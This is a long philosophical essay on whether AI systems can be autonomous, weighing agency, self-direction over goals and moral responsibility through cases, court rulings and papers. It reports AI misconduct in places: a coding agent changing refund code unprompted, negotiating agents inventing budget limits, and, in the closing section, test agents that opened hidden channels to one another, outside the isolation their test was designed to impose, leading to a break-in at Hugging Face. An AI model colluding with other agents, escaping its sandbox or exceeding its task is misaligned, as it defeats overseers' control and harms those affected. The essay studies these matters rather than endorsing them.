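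Robotics offers a plainer example. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) holds that a guide robot must not let a visually impaired person cross the road when a car is approaching. If the person says "go" and the robot stays put, it disobeys an order so that it can carry out the mission its designers gave it. The robot shows useful self-direction in how it pursues that mission, but it did not choose the goal of keeping pedestrians safe.

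*The Architectural Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system competent enough to drive safely would be able to refuse instructions without being trained to do so. On this account, safe driving requires the system to monitor whether following its route still serves the purpose of the trip, such as staying on the road and not hitting a truck. The same monitoring would let it notice a bad instruction and act otherwise. Even if this is right, the car would be rejecting the instruction because it conflicts with safe driving, whereas the Social Europe test requires it to reject one because of something it valued for itself.

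The fact that developers trained a machine to refuse doesn't rule out that the refusal is its own either. Armies train soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and a soldier who makes a sacrifice to refuse one may be acting on a conviction that is fully his own. The conviction is presumably his because he understands and accepts it, and would hold to it under pressure. Dismissing every trained refusal because it was trained again relies on the unrestricted form of premise 2, which the example of the doctor refuted.

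A minority of agents in the incident refused to take part and called it unethical. The essay attributes these refusals to statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. That inconsistency is evidence against the refusals being principled. If a coding agent refuses to delete customer records in three runs out of ten and complies in the other seven, with nothing changed except chance, it is hard to credit it with a principle. Yet people are inconsistent too, and an agent that refused all ten times might only have had more thorough training.

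Neither obedience nor refusal alone can show whether a system has its own goals. A better experiment would vary the wording of the request, offer the system reasons to comply, and check whether its refusals are consistent with the reasons it cites. This could show whether the refusals come from something stable and responsive to reasons, but we would still need an account of what makes that thing the system's own.

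The author also claims that real agents would have tried to break out in order to be free. This assumes that any being with its own goals must have freedom as one of them. But a being could care only about proving theorems, have chosen that life knowingly, and have no interest in escaping.

### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (João Dias Ferreira, September 2026) proposes classifying a system as autonomous according to whether anybody holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals come from. A mandate is an authorisation that states what an agent may do on a principal's behalf and that the principal can revoke. The system must first qualify as an agent, which requires perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraint and feedback. The agent is then autonomous at any time when no mandate is in force, and delegated otherwise.

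Under this scheme, the shop's coding agent is delegated because the developer can withdraw the task. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even though its designers gave it the goal of winning. Ferreira says explicitly that an agent's goals may come from outside, provided others have fully transferred them to it.

Ferreira separates an agent's mandate from its ownership. The principal sets the mandate by deciding what the agent is entitled to do. The owner keeps the agent running, directly or through an operator, and can shut it down. These may be different parties, as when a software vendor runs an agent for a customer. The customer can end the agent's authority to act for her without shutting it down, and the vendor can switch it off. An autonomous agent has no principal, but Ferreira still wants it to have an identifiable owner with a working off-switch.

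This makes autonomy much easier to check than it is on Frankfurt's view or Mele's, since a lawyer could check it by reading the contract. It also keeps part of the word's older political meaning, in which a region whose parliament the central government may dissolve at will is less autonomous than a region not subject to that power, regardless of who first drafted its laws.

This account of self-direction has odd results. Suppose the shop goes bankrupt overnight and its agent keeps setting prices because nobody remembered to stop it. If the agent's mandate lapsed with the company, and the agent meets Ferreira's conditions for agency, it became autonomous at that moment, without any change in what it does or why. An AI that had thought hard about its ends and chosen to work for a hospital, however, would count as delegated for as long as the hospital could withdraw its authority. A human solicitor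 acting for a client would also count as delegated, but nobody would infer that she does not govern herself.

If we accept Ferreira's use of the word "autonomy", the game-playing program is a counterexample to the claim that an autonomous system must set its own goals. A defender of the three-condition definition will answer that Ferreira is describing independence from a principal, which a system can have without governing itself. The bankrupt shop's agent supports this answer, because nobody is left to give it orders and its only purpose is still the one it was given.

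## Whether an autonomous system must be responsible for what it does

If the bankrupt shop's forgotten agent starts overcharging customers, nobody is giving it orders, but it would be strange to blame the agent. One person might say that it has become autonomous, so its former owners are no longer to blame. Another might say that it was never autonomous, because nobody can sensibly blame it for anything. Both rely on a link between autonomy and responsibility, and three claims about that link are easy to confuse:

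- Autonomy requires responsibility, so whatever is autonomous is responsible for what it does.
- Responsibility requires autonomy, so whatever is responsible for what it does is autonomous.
- Autonomy and responsibility have a common ground, meaning that both depend on the same underlying capacity.

The three-condition definition depends on the claim that autonomy requires responsibility. To refute that claim, a critic needs an example of something that is autonomous but not responsible. A person who is responsible but not autonomous would refute only the converse, that responsibility requires autonomy, which the definition does not assume.

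Radoilska (2022), in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, observes that philosophers often assume, without arguing for it, that autonomy and responsibility are closely related. She suggests that they overlap because both involve acting for one's own reasons, which requires rationality and control. But two things can depend on the same capacity without either requiring the other. Reading and handwriting both depend on knowing the alphabet, yet someone with a broken wrist can read but not write. The overlap supports defining autonomy to require responsibility only if the shared capacity is enough for responsibility, since anything autonomous would then be responsible.

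The responsibility in question is moral. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), says it opens a person to responses such as resentment, gratitude, praise and blame. A person can be morally responsible without having done anything wrong, and having a job to do is not enough to make someone morally responsible. Fischer imagines a dean who forces someone at gunpoint to chair a department. The new chair has the duties of the post, but we would not blame her for neglecting them. The shop could likewise give the coding agent the duty of handling refunds without making it an appropriate target for resentment.

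### The case for requiring responsibility

The best argument that autonomy requires responsibility starts from what governing an action involves:

1. Someone who governs an action decides on it for her own reasons and controls whether it happens.
2. Such an action expresses her judgement about what is worth doing.
3. Other people can sensibly ask her to justify that judgement, and praise or criticise her for it.
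4. Being open to such demands is what moral responsibility consists in.
5. So anyone who governs an action is responsible for it.

Suppose the shop's developer drops the discount scheme because she thinks it confuses people, and regular customers complain. She can't say both that the decision was hers and that it had nothing to do with her.

Radoilska describes two philosophers who tie autonomy to responsibility. For Ben Colburn, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This requires voluntary choice, and anyone who chooses voluntarily takes on responsibility for the consequences. McAninch holds that being active in one's conduct means being committed either to standing by one's motives as good reasons or to disowning them. Knutzen expects a theory of autonomy to explain the idea that autonomy brings fairly robust responsibility, and argues that "formal" theories,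 which try to avoid controversial assumptions about values, have trouble doing so.

One objection is that autonomy seems to free people from having to answer to anyone for decisions that are nobody else's business. In *Re MB*, a 1997 case that Radoilska cites, an English court ruled that a mentally competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all", even if she will die.

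But the ruling only shows that others may not demand an explanation from the patient or override her refusal. The refusal is still attributable to her, and if she refused out of spite towards her family, they could reasonably be hurt by it. Fischer thinks someone can be responsible even when it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The patient's case refutes the claim that autonomous people must account to others for everything they do, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

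Step 3 is easier to dispute. It assumes that anyone who can govern an action can also understand moral criticism of it, but some philosophers think it is possible to have the first ability without the second.

### Philosophers who separate autonomy from responsibility

Fischer calls responsibility "necessary but not sufficient" for autonomy. Suppose a man thinks he ought to go home but stays for another drink and misses his daughter's birthday dinner. He acted freely enough to deserve blame, but it is doubtful that he acted autonomously, because he went against his own view of what he should do. In Fischer's metaphor, the man did not listen to his own voice.

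Fischer thinks philosophers lost sight of this difference through "mission creep". Frankfurt's 1971 essay was about the freedom that responsibility needs. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether people endorsed their desires because of a judgement about what was best. Frankfurt and others later used the same idea to describe a person's true self, which is closer to autonomy. Critics argued that people act freely only when they act on what they judge reasonable. Fischer finds this plausible for autonomy but wrong for responsibility, since the man who stayed for a drink is responsible. He returned to the subject in *Responsibility and autonomy* (2012).

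Nomy Arpaly argues that "autonomy" has too many meanings to explain responsibility. In her 2002 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, these include managing without help, independence of mind, authenticity and a right to make one's own decisions. Someone deciding whether to blame a person risks confusing these meanings by asking whether that person is autonomous. In *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, Arpaly adds that writers often assert "too quickly" that autonomy is important for moral responsibility.

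One of Arpaly's examples is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he has a duty to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but finds that he can't. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to good moral reasons, even though he doesn't recognise them as such. But he isn't governing himself, since he doesn't do what he has decided he ought to do. Huck and the man at the bar are both responsible without being self-governing, so neither is a counterexample to the definition.

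Arpaly's warning about ambiguity affects the definition, because whether autonomy requires responsibility depends on which meaning of "autonomy" is intended. A fox that finds its own food is autonomous in the sense of managing without help, but it isn't responsible for anything. A person who is autonomous in the sense of having a right to run her own affairs is usually an adult who can also be held responsible for them. The definition is plausible only if autonomy means self-governance, so its defenders can't switch to the sense of managing without help when they discuss machines.

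Oshana (2002), in *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, distinguishes being autonomous, which describes a person's life as a whole, from acting autonomously on one occasion. Responsibility for an act seems closely tied to acting autonomously, and she thinks people have wrongly concluded that responsibility also requires an autonomous life. Radoilska quotes her on submissive people, who follow others' lead but can still understand a moral complaint. They are responsible even though they are not autonomous.

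Oshana also argues that autonomy and responsibility require different kinds of rationality, and this is a more serious problem for the definition. Autonomy needs only "thin" rationality, the ability to find suitable means and keep one's plans consistent, while responsibility needs a "thick" kind that includes being able to recognise moral reasons. A man might plan his career, revise his aims when they disappoint him and resist anyone who tries to run his life, yet be unable to see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Unless something else disqualifies him, he is autonomous because he has thin rationality, but not responsible because he lacks the thick kind.

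A defender of the definition could follow Kant and argue that this man does not govern himself, because self-governance includes grasping principles that apply to everyone. This saves the definition by making autonomy much more demanding, and someone who thinks of autonomy as running one's own life has little reason to accept it.

The defender could also argue that the man is responsible in one sense. Fischer, following Gary Watson, separates two kinds of moral response, judging someone's character as cruel or generous and feeling resentment or gratitude towards him. We can call the man cruel even if resenting him is pointless because he'd never understand why. Autonomy may require responsibility only in this weaker sense of being open to judgements of character. But that requirement is less useful for denying that machines are autonomous, because people might come to describe a negotiating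 program as ruthless or fair without thinking that it made sense to resent it.

### Animals and young children

A cat decides when to go out, where to hunt and whether to come when called. If it kills a robin, its owner may be upset, but nobody thinks the cat is to blame. A three-year-old who insists on dressing herself and refuses her dinner also directs much of her day. When she bites her brother, her parents correct her but don't think she is guilty in the way an adult would be. Fischer says it would be a category mistake to resent a goldfish. According to *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016), the standard view is that adult humans are moral agents and animals are not.

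If the cat and the toddler are autonomous, then autonomy doesn't require responsibility. The usual reply is that they lack moral autonomy. The cat does what it wants but doesn't hold itself to any rule. It has something like operational autonomy, and even some self-direction over ends, but not self-governance.

If "moral autonomy" just means the sort of autonomy that makes someone responsible, then beings that are not responsible lack it by definition, and this reply proves nothing. Its defender needs a test for self-governance that does not mention responsibility. Frankfurt's test of higher-order desires would work, since he thinks animals have no such desires, and a toddler has few if any.

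Older children are harder to classify. If a nine-year-old decides to stop eating meat, against her family's habits, gives her reasons and sticks to it for a year, she governs that part of her life. People also hold nine-year-olds responsible for lying, though less strictly than adults. Autonomy and responsibility seem to increase together as children grow up. We'd expect this if autonomy required responsibility, but also if both depended on the same maturing capacities, so the example of children doesn't settle whether autonomy requires responsibility.

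| Case | Self-governing? | Morally responsible? | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who stays for another drink | Not on this occasion | Yes | Responsibility requires autonomy |
| Submissive person | No | Yes | Responsibility requires autonomy |
| Planner who can't see moral reasons | Yes, if thin rationality is enough | Open to judgements of character, perhaps not to resentment | Autonomy requires responsibility |
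| Cat | No | No | Neither |
| Nine-year-old vegetarian | In part | In part | Neither |

### The responsibility gap

People have long thought that responsibility depends on control and knowledge, an idea that Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) traces to Aristotle. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the makers and operators of machines that learn lack this knowledge, because nobody can predict, even in principle, what such a machine will do after it has learned from experience. If people aren't responsible for what they couldn't have predicted, the makers and operators aren't responsible for the machine's behaviour. Matthias thinks society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which existing ideas about responsibility leave nobody to blame.

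Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on its repairs for a year and learns that customers who write in capital letters stop complaining once they get a larger refund. It starts giving them larger refunds, and polite customers get less than the shop owes them. Nobody wrote this rule, and the developer had no particular reason to test for it. It isn't obvious who committed the injustice against the polite customers.

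Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. We'd call this a war crime if a human pilot did it. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose its targets badly. The commanding officer ordered it into battle but didn't control what it chose to attack. The machine made the choice, but holding someone responsible requires that it at least make sense to reward or punish them, and Sparrow argues that this makes no sense for a machine that can't suffer. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. He also compares them to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for adults to fully control but not autonomous enough to bear full responsibility.

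Matthias and Sparrow both describe a machine that is autonomous enough to displace human blame and yet unfit to bear it. Under the three-condition definition, no such machine can exist. These three statements can't all be true:

- The machine is autonomous.
- The machine is not responsible for what it does.
- Whatever is autonomous is responsible for what it does.

A defender of the definition will reject the first statement. If the weapon isn't autonomous, it is a complicated piece of equipment, and people remain responsible for their equipment. On this view, the apparent gap in responsibility is a confusion caused by calling the weapon "autonomous".

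Matthias's argument depends on the fact that the machine learns and nobody can predict the results, not on the word "autonomous". Even if we called the shop's agent a tool, the developer would still have had no way of knowing that it would short-change polite customers. The definition therefore changes what we call the machine but doesn't close the responsibility gap. Sparrow's case is somewhat more vulnerable, since he excuses the officer partly because the weapon makes its own choices, and a critic can deny that it chooses anything. But even if the critic is right, the officer did not know what the weapon would attack.

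Under this definition, a company can no longer argue that its product was autonomous and therefore to blame. It would have to say what it couldn't foresee and why it released the product anyway.

To close the responsibility gap, a critic has to deny that unpredictability excuses people. Someone who sets off fireworks in a dry forest can't predict where the sparks will land, but she knows they might start a fire. Similarly, an officer who knows that a weapon chooses targets unpredictably can be to blame for using it near soldiers who might surrender. This argument covers many of the worrying cases, but not a harm that came as a complete surprise after careful testing. If we regard that harm as an accident, nobody has to be to blame for it, just as when lightning strikes a house. There seems to be a gap only if we also think somebody committed a wrong, and a machine that isn't a moral agent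 can't have committed one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four and place Matthias's concern in the first, in which no one can fairly be blamed. In the other three, the people in charge may be unable to explain what a system did, public bodies may be unable to account for it to citizens, and engineers may not regard preventing harm as part of their job. Showing that a system isn't autonomous would not solve any of these problems.

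A definition can also obscure who is responsible. A commentary in HuffPost criticises the US Department of Defense for treating autonomy as a capability of a combined "human-machine cognitive system". When critics worry about a weapon that decides by itself to fire, the department can answer that the system includes a human. The commentary asks where that human is, and whether it is the commander, the general or the president.

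### The argument that engineered machines cannot be responsible

Many arguments against robot responsibility name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, emotion or moral understanding. Roboticists then answer that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä try to avoid this exchange by granting that engineers could build in every capacity that moral agency requires. They argue that robots would still not be responsible, because of how they got those capacities:

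1. A robot needs some objective that other people gave it, such as a score to maximise. Even a robot that learns needs one, or it would have no motivation to learn.
2. The robot cannot get rid of this objective.
3. On Mele's account, a value that an agent can't get rid of, and didn't arrange to have, is compelled and so not authentically the agent's own.
4. Actions rooted in compelled values are not autonomous.
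5. Moral responsibility requires autonomy.
6. So the robot is not morally responsible for actions rooted in that objective.

They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, abandons nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him heavily, but he was able to give up the values it gave him.

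One objection is that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that engineering is more like the dean's treatment of Beth than like growing up.

This reply doesn't fully work. Most parents didn't choose to care about their children and couldn't stop if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves point out that a value can be compelled in Mele's sense even if nobody did the compelling, so a value that came from evolution can be compelled too. It would follow that parents aren't responsible for what they do out of love for their children, which is hard to believe. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can at least reconsider how they act on such feelings, as the mercenary reconsidered his loyalties. But being able to reconsider is a capacity, and they have granted that a robot could have every capacity a person has.

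The argument from history probably applies to the coding agent, which cannot remove the tendencies that training gave it. But the agent also lacks the required capacities, so the critic hardly needs this argument.

The argument's premise is that responsibility requires autonomy, and its conclusion is that robots are not responsible because they aren't autonomous. This doesn't support the three-condition definition, which depends on the converse claim that autonomy requires responsibility. Someone who accepts both claims must say that autonomy and responsibility always occur together, and risks arguing in a circle if they use the absence of each as evidence for the absence of the other.

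Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) extend the conclusion to partial responsibility, arguing that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. They reject the suggestion, made by some philosophers, that a person and a machine working together form a hybrid agent and that the machine bears a share of the responsibility for what the pair does. On their view, the coding agent doesn't share the blame for a bad refund with the developer, however much of the work it did.

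### Delegated agency

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, explains how machines can act for people without being responsible for what they do. He distinguishes moral agency, the capacity for intentional action based on normative understanding and accountability, from artificial agency, behaviour that appears goal-directed but derives from programmed or trained objectives. Delegated agency is artificial agency that people authorise and constrain for a specific purpose. In this account, responsibility belongs to the people who delegate to the system and those who design it.

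Radanliev draws on old stories about artificial helpers, asking of each what authority people handed over, how they could interrupt the helper, and where things went wrong. Talos, a guardian in Greek myth, had a limited mandate and a single weak point. The Golem of Jewish folklore protected people on condition that they could override it. Radanliev's questions also apply to the coding agent. Its mandate was to repair the shop's prices inside one folder, the round limit would have stopped it, and the most likely failure was a change to refunds that nobody reviewed.

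These questions are useful for designing safeguards, but they don't resolve the problem Matthias raised. Radanliev's definition of moral agency includes accountability, so it follows that machines without accountability are not moral agents. He acknowledges that opacity and limited control make it harder to say who is responsible. His claim that responsibility stays with people is about where it ought to lie. One can agree that the developer ought to take responsibility for the agent's refunds and still wonder whether she deserves blame for a pattern she could not have noticed.

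If the developer had asked a junior colleague, rather than a program, to fix the prices and he had cheated polite customers, he would be to blame, and she might share the blame for supervising him badly. When she delegates to a program, there is nobody else to share the blame. That doesn't mean she deserves the colleague's share as well as her own, because she has done no more wrong than in the first case.

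In a paper previously titled *Structural Conditions of Agency and the Misattribution of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Kahl accepts "agentic" as an engineers' label for carrying out tasks autonomously, but denies that this operational autonomy amounts to the kind of agency relevant to responsibility. He argues that such agency arises from something the program lacks, "continuity pressure", which is the need to keep a single source of evaluation across mutually exclusive futures.

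A woman deciding whether to emigrate or stay with her ailing father, for example, can't do both, and she will have to live with her choice and judge it. The coding agent is under no such pressure, because the shop can run ten copies on the same bug, keep the best repair and delete the rest, and no copy has to live with what the others did. Kahl argues that planning and optimisation presuppose a unified standard of evaluation but don't create one. A system can therefore be very good at meeting standards it didn't set.

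If Kahl is right, the coding agent has operational autonomy without responsibility, so responsibility is not necessary for autonomy in the engineers' sense. His account supports the definition better when "autonomy" means self-governance, because authoring one's own standards is close to self-governance, and he ties responsibility to the same authorship. But this seems to show that self-governance and responsibility have a common basis, rather than that responsibility should be listed as a separate condition. Once we know that a system does not author its standards, we learn nothing more about its autonomy from the fact that nobody can blame it.

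### How courts assign liability without settling autonomy

The shop's polite customers want their money back, and a court can order a refund without deciding whether the agent governs itself. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that lawyers already have most of the tools for such cases. Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Nay is a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics and chief executive of Norm Ai, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats AI agents.

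They argue that legal intent has never been a description of what goes on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge and intentions to them. A court could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the company that deployed the agent.

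Gervais and Nay separate three issues. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and standing. Attribution concerns whose intent and responsibility an act counts as. Governance covers practical arrangements such as insurance and regulation. Courts can attribute an agent's conduct to a company without giving the agent any legal status. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional, which can be applied to the shop's agent:

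1. *Autonomy and initiative* is how far the system's behaviour went beyond what people told it to do. The agent changed the refund code unprompted, so this factor is present to some degree.
2. *Goal persistence* is whether the system kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles. The agent did so when the refund test failed.
3. *Inducement of reliance* is whether the designers built the system to win people's trust. This barely applies to an agent that only edits code, but would apply if it chatted with customers.
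4. *Opacity* is how hard it is to explain what the system did. The log records each edit but may not reveal why the model requested it.
5. *Deployment context* is how risky the setting is and how vulnerable the people affected are. A shop's refunds carry less risk than medicine or a chatbot for children.

Gervais and Nay report two experiments to support the factors. In fifty trials, an agent had to set up a server while the experimenters introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different objective. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, two agents always reached agreement, and they made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. The results call for caution because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, generated and ran the experiments and made the preliminary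 evaluation with little human steering.

The server experiment also shows how much legal autonomy differs from self-governance. Courts may treat an agent's refusal to give up its objective as a sign of intent, but a critic who thinks autonomy requires revising one's own goals could cite the same fifty trials as evidence that the agent isn't autonomous.

Gervais and Nay also reverse the reasoning behind the responsibility gap, since giving an agent more discretion usually increases the principal's risk in contract and tort law. If a company tells its agent to "negotiate the best available terms", it can't easily disown a surprising deal, because it chose to leave the terms open. According to the policy organisation interface, British law on self-driving vehicles also shifts more responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as vehicles become more autonomous.

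Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, report that legislators and tribunals have taken similar positions. A California statute signed in October 2025, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a fourteen-year-old who had used a chatbot, a Florida federal court let several claims about the product's design proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a person. Lee and colleagues note that the five factors are not an established legal test.

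Other proposals assign liability without first settling whether machines are autonomous. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts tort cases by how a person and an AI system interacted, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on acting together, but it does not claim that AI systems are co-agents in the full moral or legal sense. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI, partly because it could shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control.

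Gervais and Nay compare this with the way courts treat animals. If a dog known to be dangerous bites a visitor, the keeper is liable, and the court does not have to decide what the dog intended. AI systems differ in that people design their objectives, so a court can examine the design as well as how the system was kept.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay look for guilt in the decision to deploy the machine, not in the machine itself. Someone acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company may therefore be reckless if it knows its agent deceives people in negotiations and releases it without safeguards, even if nobody there intended a particular fraud. If the company tested the agent carefully and saw no sign of deception, a court could still order compensation, but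 there may be nobody it would be fair to punish.

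## The three conditions tested together on particular cases

A court can make a company pay for its agent's mistakes without deciding whether the agent is autonomous. Critics who deny that it is autonomous usually appeal to several conditions at once, so it matters how those conditions work together. The published argument closest to the three-condition definition appears in a short essay on AI ethics, the University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025). It runs:

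1. Autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and genuine free will.
2. Humans have all of these, because they can reflect, create ethical principles and answer for their actions.
3. Robots and AI systems have none of them, because programming and external inputs determine what they do.
4. So robots and AI systems are not autonomous, and people should call them "independently functional".

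Self-legislation is close to self-direction over ends, and free will takes the place of agency.

### The Cape Town argument, premise by premise

The essay translates the Greek word for autonomy as "self-law", so the claim that autonomy requires self-legislation is nearly a tautology. The claim is informative only with an account of what giving oneself a law involves, and the essay follows Kant on this. It must mean the capacity to act on self-given principles, since most people don't consult a universal law when making everyday choices, such as where to go on holiday.

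The case for including responsibility is weaker. The essay observes that people who call something autonomous also expect it to act morally and answer for what it does, but people can associate two ideas without one requiring the other. The essay also draws on Beauchamp and Childress's theory from medical ethics. As the essay reports it, a competent person's choice is autonomous if it is intentional, shows comprehension and free will, and is free of internal and external influences. The essay infers that an autonomous being must understand praise and blame. But a patient who agrees to an operation has to comprehend the operation, and the theory, as reported, doesn't mention blame. Oshana's distinction between thin and thick rationality allows for a man who can weigh up surgery perfectly well and still can't see why cruelty is wrong.

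The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 without premise 2. But premise 2 requires that humans have free will, which limits what the term can mean and makes premise 3 harder to defend. Suppose that genes, upbringing and present circumstances determine everything the shop's developer does, as programming and inputs determine what the coding agent does. If determination rules out free will, she has none, and premise 2 is false. If free will is compatible with determination, as many philosophers think, then premise 3 gives no reason to deny it to machines. A defender of the argument could reply that nothing fully determines human choices, but would then have to explain why indeterminacy helps, given that randomness in a chatbot's answers doesn't give the chatbot purposes.

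The essay's better reason for premise 3 is that machines act "without understanding or moral concern". A care robot that reminds a nursing-home resident to take his tablets can't ask whether it should, even if he has thought carefully about his treatment and decided to stop. This reason doesn't depend on any view about determinism. It applies less easily to a language model, which can write a sensible paragraph about the resident's right to refuse. A critic then has to show that the paragraph doesn't amount to understanding.

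The conclusion that machines cannot be autonomous also goes further than the premises. The essay describes how machines "currently operate", which supports only the claim that they are not autonomous now. By the essay's own account, a self-aware system able to revise its own ethical framework would reopen the question.

A more modest argument would keep most of what is persuasive here without depending on free will or blame. The argument would be that autonomy requires being able to understand and revise the principles one acts on, and that present machines can't do this, so they aren't autonomous. Someone could still dispute either premise.

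### "Independence" as a replacement

The essay recommends the term "independence" because it means freedom from external control without implying self-rule or moral responsibility. This distinction is real and matches the one between operational autonomy and self-governance. But under premise 3, external inputs determine what machines do, so machines are hardly free from external control. "Independence" therefore needs a narrower meaning, such as working without supervision during a task.

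Calling a machine "independent" doesn't specify what it is independent of. A care robot may need no instructions from a nurse but still rely on a network connection, the maker's updates and a doctor's care plan. A nursing home that bought an "independent" robot might reasonably expect it to keep working when the internet went down. The word "independence" also has a political history, because colonies have fought for independence.

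The essay warns that people who call AI autonomous risk giving up human responsibility for what it does, but it offers no evidence that using the word has this effect.

### Whether the conditions are distinct

If nothing can direct itself without acting, then self-direction entails agency, and the three-condition definition doesn't need to list agency separately. In the notation used for agency earlier, with S(x) for "x directs itself", "if A(x), then S(x)" and "if S(x), then G(x)" together imply "if A(x), then G(x)". Rehak's account also builds responsibility into agency. Self-direction would then entail both of the other conditions, and the definition would need only self-direction.

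A definition can include a redundant condition and still be true. "A square has four sides, four equal sides and four right angles" is true, even though anything with four equal sides has four sides. The redundancy can mislead, however, because a list of three conditions suggests three separate tests. A critic who reports that a machine lacks both agency and self-direction seems to have found two faults, but on this view any machine that lacks agency also lacks self-direction.

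Whether self-direction entails agency depends on whether a system chooses its goals or only the means to them. Choosing or rejecting a goal seems to require agency, but choosing means may not. A self-driving laboratory picks its next experiment, yet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that it is an agent. The best way to repair the definition is to use agency to specify what kind of thing can be autonomous, and self-direction over goals to specify which agents are. Defining a bachelor as an unmarried man works the same way. The two parts are not redundant, because a toddler is an agent but does not direct its own goals enough to be autonomous.

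Responsibility causes a different problem. An argument is circular if it uses a lack of autonomy and a lack of responsibility as evidence for each other. The University of Cape Town essay comes close to doing this. It says that autonomy presupposes a grasp of praise and blame, and that this grasp is rooted partly in "intentional self-governance", which is one of the essay's own translations of autonomy.

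One could avoid the circularity by defining responsibility without mentioning autonomy, for instance as the ability to recognise moral reasons and change one's conduct in response. This would make the definition of autonomy testable, but also open to Oshana's objection that a person can run his own life without this ability. It seems better to drop responsibility from the definition and treat it as something that usually accompanies self-governance in beings that understand moral reasons. Under the revised definition, a system governs itself only if it is an agent that can assess and revise its own goals.

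### Five ordinary cases

A shop's stock program orders forty boxes of tea whenever fewer than ten remain. The owner chose both numbers. The program may run for years without anyone looking at it, but it has no goals, nobody would hold it responsible for a surplus of tea, and it counts as an agent only under the loosest definitions.

The coding agent is harder to classify as an agent, but it is just as clearly not autonomous under the three-condition definition, because it isn't morally responsible and can't revise the goals it receives. Failing either condition is enough to rule out autonomy, so the long dispute about whether it has agency doesn't affect the result.

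The case of an employee under orders shows that it matters whether the conditions are applied to the person or to the task. A warehouse worker's manager tells him to destroy returned coats that are still wearable. He thinks this is wasteful but does it anyway. Within the task, he resembles the coding agent, since someone else chose the goal and he has little say over the method. But he can object or resign, and people might blame him for going along with it. He is autonomous as a person even though his job gives him almost nothing to decide. As with the solicitor, he must differ from the coding agent in having a standpoint outside the task from which he could object.

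Suppose the shop is a limited company. Its board can switch from selling tea to selling bicycles, and customers resent the company, not just its staff, when it cheats them. If a company can act and be at fault, it meets all three conditions without having a mind of its own. Anyone who accepts this can't exclude machines merely because they aren't conscious. One could instead say that only the directors and employees act, and that talk of what the company wants is shorthand. That position is reasonable, but it gives up a common use of "autonomous", as in "autonomous institutions".

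A six-year-old meets the agency condition but only partly meets the other two. She acts for reasons, is responsible for some of what she does and chooses some of her aims. We can't use the definition to classify her until we specify how much responsibility and self-direction it requires. Without that threshold, two people could agree about everything she can do and still disagree about whether she is autonomous.

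### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each one, an agent received a program with a known weakness and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that weakness. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to see the most its models could do. The test's design kept the agents away from the internet and from one another.

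Many of the tasks appear to have had no solution. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of them, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible. OpenAI hadn't intended this. Starting on July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days.

The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that agents stuck on impossible tasks had discovered a way to leave messages for each other. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6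 Sol, which was already publicly available, accounted for the rest.

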